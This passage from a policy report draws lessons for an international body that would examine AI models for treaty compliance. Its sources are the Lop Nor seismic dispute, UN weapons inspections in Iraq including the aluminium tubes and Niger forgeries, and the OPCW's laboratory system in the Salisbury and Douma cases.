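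SWP points out that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation and that it declined an earlier American invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. An innocent government might do the same to keep its activities at Lop Nor secret, so this behavior is only weak evidence of guilt.

### Nine months later

US and Chinese officials were due to meet in Geneva on 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance. On 30 September the United States blew up a tunnel with chemical explosives to learn what a decoupled nuclear test would look like. Trevithick's *U.S.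 Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the experiment with the suspicions about China. The experiment may help with interpreting future tremors, but it cannot add any recordings from June 2020.

In November the CTBTO rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One team played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. But Floyd confirmed to the Russian newspaper Kommersant that real inspections must wait until the treaty enters into force (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

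Even if the test-ban treaty were in force, inspectors might not be able to settle the Lop Nor case now. The radioactive gases that best reveal a recent underground test decay within weeks or months, and the United States made its accusation more than five years after the tremor. Inspectors who knew where to dig could still look for a cavity or longer-lived traces.

### Why one dispute ended and the other did not

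| | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nor, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.25 to 3.9, depending on the analyst | 2.75 (US figure) |
| Yield, if it was an ordinary explosion | About 50 tonnes | About 10 tonnes |
| Main recordings | Stations in Norway, Finland and Russia | One station in Kazakhstan |
| Data centre's finding | A position at sea | Two small events, cause unknown |
| Independent seismologists | Earthquake, though NORSAR was less sure | NORSAR could not confirm or refute a test |
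| Accused state | Said it was an earthquake | Denied any test |
| Accuser | Withdrew the suspicion after 80 days | Maintains the accusation |

Both events were well below the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold, the 1997 event at about a tenth of it and the 2020 event at about a fiftieth. The threshold describes what the network can detect worldwide, but monitoring can be more sensitive in particular regions. Near Novaya Zemlya, Richards and Kim thought that monitoring worked down to magnitude 3 or lower, because the region had many stations and one of them had recorded earlier explosions at the site. Seismologists can similarly lower the threshold near Lop Nor by searching for faint signals that match recordings of past events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) applies this technique to the day of the alleged test.

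The Novaya Zemlya dispute was also easier to resolve because the tremor's location was nearly enough to settle it. Once seismologists had placed the tremor under the sea, their disagreement about the wave ratios hardly mattered. At Lop Nor, a more precise location might have cleared China if it had been far from the test site, but a location at the site would not have shown what had happened there.

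Cooperation also mattered in 1997, when Russian seismologists shared their recordings and worked directly with the Norwegians. That would be harder with China today. By July 2026, China had held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges for more than 18 months, according to supporters and a US senator quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

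When the evidence is weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2020 recording is three times as likely if China set off an explosion as if it did not. A government that started at a 50% chance of an explosion should move to 75%, while one that started at 5% should move only to about 14%. They would still disagree, even though both had read the evidence correctly. If the recording were a thousand times as likely under an explosion, they would nearly agree, at 99.9% and 98%. A government with secret evidence can become more confident itself, but it cannot expect others to share that confidence without seeing the evidence.

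### Thresholds for examining models

A secretariat that examined AI models would also be most useful where the evidence was strong, and the strength of the evidence would depend on the question. It might easily recognise a lightly modified copy of a well-known open-weight model, but it would have little chance of proving that a developer had distilled a small amount of data from a closed one. It would probably also struggle to prove the claim that Moonshot used Fable to develop Kimi K3. A secretariat should therefore publish a detection threshold for each kind of question before any dispute arises. It could then say that a case falls below the threshold, as the CTBTO did about Lop Nor, without seeming to protect the accused.

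Limits on training compute are more like the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons than like the test ban. US officials accused Moscow for years of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, but Sykes explains that the official American formula overestimated Soviet yields. Two Air Force seismologists found signs of the error soon after the signing, but their superiors resisted. The argument ended only when each country set off an explosion close to the limit and let the other measure it from nearby. Rival states could likewise let each other observe training runs close to an agreed compute limit.

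Negotiators of an AI agreement can also choose a limit that suits the available forensic methods, an option the test ban's negotiators gave up by banning explosions of every size. If forensic estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could specify two responses. An estimate above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as strong evidence of a violation, while one between 1 and 3 × 10²⁴ would only entitle the secretariat to ask for training records. A developer could still exceed the limit slightly and hope that its records looked convincing, but the secretariat would not have to accuse anyone based on an estimate that might be wrong.

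That arrangement depends on the records surviving. Seismologists could return to the readings from June 2020 because monitoring stations keep their data. An AI developer can delete its training logs and intermediate copies of a model within minutes, so the agreement would have to require developers to keep them for several years.

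## Weapons inspections in Iraq: intelligence inside and outside an international body

In the two seismic disputes, analysts in rival countries could work from the same recordings, but inspectors in Iraq had to find most of their evidence inside the country they were investigating. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but they often needed national intelligence services to tell them where to look.

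### What UNSCOM got from governments

UNSCOM relied on governments for nearly everything. A review by its successor, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, explains that governments seconded almost all of UNSCOM's staff and paid them. Many people expected the job to take no more than a year, so there seemed little point in hiring permanent staff. Governments also supplied equipment, satellite images and tips.

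Some information went from inspectors back to governments. When inspectors found equipment that could have both civilian and military uses, they routinely asked the country that had sold it for details, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Governments also learned whether their tips had been right.

The inspectors needed this help because Iraq was hiding much of its weapons programmes. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq initially kept back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, and later said it had secretly destroyed them. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples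 of lessons learned* (2005).

The biological programme came to light in 1995, after UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports and Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to making 30,165 litres of biological agents. Before the war, US intelligence had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain later intelligence failures in Iraq.

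### Spying through the inspectorate

Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for the United States. In January 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left the country ahead of American and British bombing, newspapers reported that the complaint was partly true. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that US officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but described it as a by-product of the search for weapons, and denied using UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

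Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over a system for listening to Iraqi communications and had never briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he left. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied letting the United States take charge of a UN operation.

A more damaging report followed in March. American technicians who installed and ran some of UNSCOM's equipment had reportedly hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM didn't know about this operation, which had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. UNSCOM could have judged for itself whether listening to Iraqi security units was worth the risk to its reputation, but it had no chance to make that judgement about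 the hidden antennas.

Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that diplomats quickly began to doubt that the inspection system would survive. Iraq had already blocked the inspections before the disclosures, but the disclosures gave it a good argument against letting the same organisation return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which waited almost three years to enter Iraq.

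UNMOVIC hired its staff on UN contracts instead of borrowing them from governments, and it put inspection and analysis in separate divisions. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to UNMOVIC, which would not give them its inspectors' data in exchange for tips. All Security Council members would learn the results from its reports.

### The aluminium tubes

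Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Two of the main American claims about Iraq's nuclear work depended on what some metal tubes were for and whether some documents were genuine, both fairly ordinary forensic questions.

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and it obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. American agencies disagreed about the tubes, and an agency's view of the tubes did not always match its view of Iraq's nuclear programme as a whole.

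| Who | Likely use of the tubes | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear weapons programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| US Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | At most a limited effort |
| IAEA, March 2003 | Rockets | No evidence of it |
| Iraq Survey Group, the US-led search after the war | Rockets | No |

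The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Department of Energy had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. Yet the US Army's experts on conventional weapons called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The Army's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 an officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA saw no need because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

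It was harder to tell whether the tubes would also work in centrifuges. Oak Ridge, one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, found that centrifuges made with them could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the poorer machines to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

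The CIA reasonably replied that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could, even if better designs existed. Iraq had made aluminium centrifuges before without much foreign help, and the tubes resembled some old designs. The Department of Energy answered that one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

More testing made the disagreement worse. A CIA contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and further tests in January 2003 initially suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the test equipment. The contractor then issued corrected results, which the CIA read as showing that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Department of Energy was unconvinced. Even an undisputed result would have settled little, because the agencies already agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge and were arguing about what Iraq intended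 to do with them.

By then the CIA's theory was almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had started with a reasonable suspicion, based on Iraq's past deceptions, and gradually came to treat it as fact. The Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed them to change their judgements.

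The IAEA could examine the history of the rocket project, which none of the American agencies had. Its inspectors collected design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and they interviewed the people involved. This evidence explained why Iraq had asked for very tight manufacturing tolerances, one of the strangest features of the case. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications. The IAEA also brought in specialists in making centrifuges, who could judge how much redesign the tubes would need.

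On 8 January 2003, six weeks after inspections resumed, the IAEA issued a preliminary assessment that the tubes were "not directly suitable" for enrichment, according to the Washington Post (2003). On 7 March, after 100 days of inspections, its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. US agencies had been arguing about the tubes for about two years.

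After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Iraq had been accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, which made the expensive imports look unnecessary, but the group put this down mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Iraq also had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, imported before 1990, that would have suited centrifuges better. CIA analysts came to accept the group's conclusion, but by March 2005 the agency had still not published a correction.

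The Department of Energy's position is a warning for any system that separates technical findings from compliance judgements. The department's experts were right about the tubes, but it still joined the majority in saying that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The department relied on thin evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. One of its analysts later told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme, though the analyst denied that anyone had applied political pressure.

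### The Niger documents

The reports about African uranium came from a foreign intelligence service. In late 2001 and early 2002 it told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, and provided what it said was the text of the agreement. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal.

The State Department's intelligence bureau soon told other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents. CIA analysts did not get copies until January 2003, and even then the agency kept repeating its earlier view to officials without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa.

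The IAEA received the documents on 4 February, almost four months after the embassy did. Its staff compared the format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They found faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong job titles. The document describing the agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. In Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*, an IAEA official said that someone had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures, but the agency could not find out who.

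The CIA accepted the IAEA's finding within four days, in an internal paper of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). In April the CIA withdrew the three original reports because they rested on the forgeries.

The CIA probably accepted this finding faster than the one about the tubes because it could check the forgery itself, using the same papers and a calendar. The finding about the tubes depended partly on Iraqi records and interviews, which the CIA expected to be false. Similarly, a secretariat will persuade a suspicious government more easily with evidence the government can examine without trusting the accused.

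The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) points out that forged papers about one deal could not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had sought it after 1991. The only offer of uranium the group uncovered came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq appears to have turned it down.

The war went ahead despite these findings. The IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at about 148 places by 17 March, when the approaching invasion cut its work short. It had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but had not finished its review. The Security Council never settled the dispute, which was resolved only after the invasion, when the occupying army searched the country.

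### The case for national intelligence

The inspectors' record before 1991 was much worse. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that IAEA inspectors then focused on the nuclear facilities that states declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Defectors and other intelligence sources helped expose the programme after the Gulf War, and Kamel's defection in 1995 brought the inspectors many documents. Baker notes that the IAEA still relies on voluntary tips from intelligence services to find secret sites.

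US intelligence had missed much of the same programme, though. In November 1990 it judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but it later concluded that Iraq had been much closer. The surprise made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which is partly why they overestimated it in 2002.

The inspectors also had advantages in 2003 that every intelligence service lacked. The Security Council had given them unusually strong powers, American troops were gathering nearby, and Iraq opened every site the IAEA asked to see. An AI secretariat could seldom count on that much cooperation. But better access explains only part of the difference, because American analysts could have learned the dimensions of Iraq's rocket without entering the country.

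UN inspectors were also prone to a milder form of the CIA's mistake. According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM was still pressing Iraq in 1998 over thousands of chemical warheads that Iraq said it had used, lost or destroyed. The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had lied for years and destroyed much of the evidence. But the Iraq Survey Group found no substantial stockpiles after the war. UNMOVIC later acknowledged that inspectors had increasingly expected Iraq to prove it had nothing left, and warned that this demand leads to endless inspections.

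### Can information flow only one way?

Blix's rule had an obvious drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that governments need to hear what inspectors found so that they can drop bad sources and send better tips. On this view, controlled exchange differs from spying because the information serves the inspection.

Governments gave the inspectors few tips. Before inspections resumed, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that contacts with intelligence agencies had produced nothing significant. In December 2002 he complained that the United States was withholding information. Near the end of the inspections, the IAEA was getting more information from governments but still called it limited. Some tips were valuable. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that one had led inspectors to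 documents.

Trading data probably wouldn't have brought UNMOVIC much more intelligence. According to a news summary by the Global Policy Forum, the White House said it was reluctant to share intelligence because UNSCOM had struggled to keep information from reaching Iraq. If that was the real reason, UNMOVIC needed better security more than it needed data to trade. UNSCOM's looser arrangements had not guaranteed fair exchange either. By Ritter's account, UNSCOM helped the United States listen in on Iraq and got nothing back.

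A strict one-way rule is also impossible to follow, because asking outsiders for help reveals some information. The IAEA sent samples to national laboratories, got one government's help to refurbish its air samplers and relied on outside centrifuge specialists. An inspector who asks a manufacturer about a serial number tells the manufacturer what Iraq owns. Blix's rule is worth keeping only as a ban on trading inspection data for intelligence. A secretariat could still disclose what an outside expert needs to answer a particular question, if it records each disclosure for members to review.

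Tips also need checking, however many governments repeat them. In November 2002, France told American officials that it too believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following March, the United States learned that the French assessment rested on the same forged documents. The main source for American claims about mobile biological weapons factories was an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who fabricated his account. The foreign service that had questioned him shared the results with the United States but would not give American officials direct access to him. A secretariat would often receive tips without access to their source, so it should treat a tip as a reason to investigate and never as evidence of a violation.

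### Inspectors from rival states and companies

An AI secretariat would have the same reason as UNSCOM to borrow staff. Few people outside the leading developers know how to train a very large model, and fewer still could tell whether a set of training records was genuine. But the borrowed experts would often work for competitors of the inspected party. Someone on loan from OpenAI who read Moonshot's training records could learn valuable methods and take them home without copying any files. Companies have blocked this kind of access before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information.

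Employing inspectors directly would help the secretariat, as it did UNMOVIC, but inspectors would still retain what they learned and could later return to a developer. The secretariat could reduce this risk by splitting the work. A specialist from a rival company might help write a test and check it on public models, while staff without ties to any competitor ran it on the inspected party's weights and records.

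Borrowed equipment could be as dangerous as borrowed staff. UNSCOM didn't find the antennas hidden in its own equipment, and hidden code in a forensic program would probably be harder to spot. A program that reads a model's weights could also copy them. The secretariat would need to inspect the source code of any donated tool and run the tool on machines with no outside connection.

When the secretariat needed outside help, it would have to ask for information rather than share what it had found. Suppose Anthropic complained about Moonshot, and the secretariat found text in Moonshot's training data that looked like Claude's answers. If it sent the text to Anthropic for confirmation, it would show Anthropic part of a competitor's dataset. It could instead ask Anthropic for the relevant access logs and do the comparison itself. Anthropic would have to trust the secretariat with sensitive records,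 but it would have more reason to do so than Moonshot because it made the complaint.

Finally, before the secretariat knows whose model it will examine, it should decide what evidence would clear a developer. It could specify which training logs and saved copies of a model it would accept, and how it would test them for forgery. If analysts can dismiss logs as fabricated whenever they contradict a fingerprint test, they might reject a developer's true account, as happened to Iraq when it said the tubes were for rockets.

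## Chemical weapons laboratories: national experts under international rules, and how disputes were decided

UNSCOM brought national experts into Iraq and could not always tell whom they were working for. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997, keeps most outside experts away from its inspections. Its own inspectors collect samples and send them, along with decoys, in unlabelled containers to national laboratories in several countries. The laboratories report which chemicals they found, and the OPCW's secretariat and member states interpret the results.

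A poisoning in the English city of Salisbury and an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, both in the spring of 2018, put this system under pressure. Russia rejected the official account of both.

### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can apply to become a designated laboratory. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the laboratory must be accredited, usually under an international standard for testing laboratories, and must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. The OPCW approves laboratories separately for environmental samples, such as soil and wood, and biomedical samples, such as blood.

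In a proficiency test, each laboratory receives two sets of three items, according to a 2026 presentation by Atas. Each set contains a sample with chemicals to identify, a blank of the same material with nothing added, and a control spiked with other chemicals. The blank reveals contamination by the laboratory and false positives, and the control reveals whether the laboratory misses chemicals that are present. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that staff at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, get 15 days to analyse their six samples.

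The OPCW grades test results from A downwards. To keep its status, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, four of them suspended. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, have grades below the standard. The two Russian laboratories, the two Chinese ones and the Iranian one scored an A in every test they took from 2023 to 2025. Lawrence Livermore and Britain's laboratory at Porton Down each got one B.

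These grades make it hard for a government to dismiss a rival's laboratory as incompetent. But they are weaker evidence of honesty, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested has a strong incentive to answer correctly.

### From the site to the laboratory

In a real investigation, inspectors seal and document each sample so that they can account for it at every stage (the chain of custody). The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands then splits the samples. The inspected state can receive a portion to test itself, and other portions go to at least two designated laboratories, as the treaty requires. The director-general chooses the laboratories, and the OPCW does not disclose their names.

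Each laboratory gets the real sample, a control and a blank in three separate containers. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore, nobody tells the laboratory which is which.

This makes cheating harder. If a government ordered its laboratory to protect an ally by reporting nothing, the laboratory would also fail to report the chemical in the control, and the OPCW would notice. If the laboratory reported a nerve agent in every container to incriminate a rival, it would also report one in the blank. Analysts might still guess which container mattered, but an honest laboratory in another country would probably contradict them.

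### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, along with his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, Britain tested samples from the victims at its own defence laboratory. That laboratory, Porton Down, is also one of those designated by the OPCW. The government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. On 12 March it gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain itself.

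Russia denied involvement and asked for samples. It argued that Britain should have used the treaty's clarification procedure, which gives a suspected state ten days to reply. Britain instead asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team took blood from all three patients and collected its own environmental samples. It also obtained portions of the British authorities' samples so that it could check Britain's analysis.

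On 12 April the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes the chemical as highly pure but does not name it. The name and structure appeared only in a classified report. Every member state could read that report, so Russia, the accused government, did not have to take the identification on trust as the public did.

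The OPCW made no finding about who had used the poison. Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said on 3 April that his scientists had identified the agent but not where it was made, and that the government had drawn on other sources to blame Russia.

Chemists can sometimes trace a substance through its impurities, but this one had almost none. In June the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died, and OPCW (2018) put the purity of a sample from that case at 97–98%. No state had declared a stock of the agent that the OPCW could use for comparison. Analysts had more evidence for tracing the sarin used in attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in 2017. Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious* reports that chemical markers in that sarin were consistent with the Syrian government's stockpile.

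On 4 April, before the OPCW had its results, Russia, China and Iran asked its Executive Council to set up a joint British-Russian investigation. Six states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The proposal needed 28 votes, two thirds of the Council's 41 members. Britain had called it perverse to let the suspect join the investigation. That objection was fair, but it did not apply to Russia's request for samples. Under the OPCW's usual practice, the state where inspectors work gets a portion of the samples, which here was Britain, the accuser. An independent laboratory could have given Russia a portion without giving it any part in the investigation.

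The decoys then caused a dispute. On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and complained that the OPCW had left this out of its report. The OPCW replied four days later that a precursor of BZ had been in the control sample it prepared to check the laboratories' work. The control worked as intended, but anyone who saw only part of a laboratory's results could mistake it for evidence. A secretariat that uses decoys should record beforehand what each container holds, seal the record and open it in front of the members after the results arrive.

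Britain had one stronger option that it never used. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members vote to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs votes in favour. But Britain would have had to name a site in Russia, and presumably it knew of none that inspectors could usefully search.

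### Douma: the first finding and the objections

On 7 April 2018 Syrian government forces were attacking Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area east of Damascus, when reports spread that gas had killed dozens of people there. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response. The OPCW's fact-finding team entered Syria the same day but did not reach the first site until 21 April, after the dead had been buried.

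The team collected 129 samples and sent 44 of them for analysis. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed in another building, were a possible source. The laboratories found no nerve agent. Without samples from the bodies, the team could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. It also had no mandate to say who was responsible.

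Syria and Russia sent long lists of objections, which OPCW (2019) published with its answers. Russia accepted that chlorine might have been present on the cylinders but argued that people had probably placed them by hand to stage an attack. One of its arguments was about speed. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height of *h* metres lands at

speed = √(2 × 9.8 × *h*) metres per second

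Russia inferred from the OPCW's diagrams that OPCW experts had used impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second, which correspond to a fall of about 45 to 180 metres. It said that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, and that a cylinder dropped from that height would land at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. That speed ignores air resistance, which would slow a blunt cylinder with fins by an amount that depends on how it tumbles. The OPCW did not make this point. It replied that its experts had worked backwards from the damage and had not assumed any height or aircraft.

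The OPCW did not adequately answer another objection. Russia pointed out that the two laboratories had analysed the same 33 environmental samples, yet their results for chlorinated chemicals matched in only one case. The OPCW replied that it treated each laboratory's findings as factual. The results probably differed because two pieces of the same plank or lump of concrete can contain different traces, and because one laboratory looked for compounds the other didn't. But the OPCW did not explain this, so readers could not tell whether the second laboratory had confirmed the first's findings.

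### The leaked dissent

In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics who doubted the official account. Robinson, one of the OPCW's critics, writes in *Five years on* that the assessment cast doubt on whether the cylinders had caused the damage to the roofs. Later that year a dissenter known as Alex alleged that most of the Douma team considered the OPCW's reports scientifically poor and possibly fraudulent. Alex made these claims only through sympathetic third parties, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019).

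The OPCW's director-general ordered an inquiry, and outside investigators interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspector A and Inspector B. Both refused to cooperate. Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had helped in Damascus and at some of the sites but was not a member of the fact-finding team. After the team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he asked university professors for help and gave them a USB drive containing confidential files. Inspector B was a member of the team but stayed at the command post in Damascus. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. The investigators found that both had breached confidentiality but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

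The two inspectors had therefore seen only part of the evidence, which is a good reason to give their views less weight than the phrase "OPCW whistleblower" suggests. But the inquiry, which was about the handling of confidential files, did not compare Inspector A's calculations with those of the OPCW's three outside experts, so it did not settle the engineering question.

*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*, a paper by critics, also objects that in March 2019 the Executive Council voted down a proposal to have the whole team brief it. Hearing the team would have taken little effort. An AI secretariat should let inspectors attach dissenting observations to a report, as the test-ban treaty does. It should also send any serious technical dissent to outside reviewers before publication, because an objection usually looks more damaging when it leaks than when it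 appears in an annex.

### What the second team added

In January 2023 a separate group, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people (OPCW, 2023). The team could not visit Douma, but it reviewed more than 19,000 files and data on 70 samples and brought in a third designated laboratory.

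Much of the team's work tested the claim that someone had faked the attack with household bleach. Both bleach and chlorine gas add chlorine atoms to phenols, a group of compounds present in concrete and wood. Each added atom makes the next one harder to attach. Bleach can add three. Adding a fourth takes concentrated chlorine gas, and the team's chemist found no scientific record of bleach doing it. Laboratories found phenols with four chlorine atoms in samples from both sites. Their presence is not conclusive by itself, since the 2019 mission had also found them in dust from a tunnel near the hospital. Those from the first building were in a piece of concrete that a third party had collected before the inspectors arrived.

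The pattern across the samples is more persuasive. Samples from near the cylinder on the roof contained phenols with three or four chlorine atoms, while those from the street contained phenols with only one or two. A sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount. One laboratory also exposed pieces of the sampled wood to fresh chlorine. The level of chlorinated phenol rose a hundredfold in some pieces but only fivefold in others, which suggests that most of the material in the second group had already reacted. Those pieces came from floor level, where chlorine would collect because it is heavier than air. Anyone faking the evidence with bleach would have had to reproduce this pattern without knowing which objects the inspectors would sample.

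Chemical analysis could not establish how the cylinders got there, because someone could also have carried a full cylinder upstairs and opened the valve. The team relied instead on computer simulations of almost 80,000 trajectories, drop tests, flight observations and witnesses. This part of the case is harder for outsiders to check. The team withheld some names and sources, and Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that the cylinders had been destroyed.

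| Objection | What the OPCW did about it | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spread bleach | Compared chlorinated chemicals across the sites | Largely |
| The two laboratories' results seldom matched | Added a third laboratory, but did not explain the mismatches in 2019 | Partly |
| Someone placed the cylinders by hand | Commissioned new simulations and drop tests | Largely, but nobody can re-examine the cylinders |
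| The OPCW left out early advice from toxicologists | Asked a new toxicologist to assess accounts from 55 people | Partly |

The last objection, made for example in TRANSCEND's *Burying Key Evidence, New OPCW Report Covers up Douma’s Unsolved Deaths*, is that the OPCW never rebutted the early advice or explained why it was omitted. Obtaining a new opinion does not explain that omission. Still, the evidence for a chlorine attack from the air is much stronger than for any version of the staging theory, for which the team found no concrete support.

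### Deciding by vote

The OPCW could name a perpetrator in 2023 only because its members had changed the rules in 2018. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously set up a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify those who used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April. Russia, Syria's ally, called the mechanism's methods flawed and vetoed several attempts to renew its mandate, which ended in November.

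Britain and 30 other states then took the matter to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted to let the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint mechanism (US draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
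| April 2018 | OPCW Executive Council | Joint British-Russian investigation of Salisbury | 6 | 15 | 17 | Failed |
| June 2018 | All OPCW members | Let the OPCW name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to declare its weapons | 29 | 3 | 9 | Passed |
| April 2021 | All OPCW members | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |

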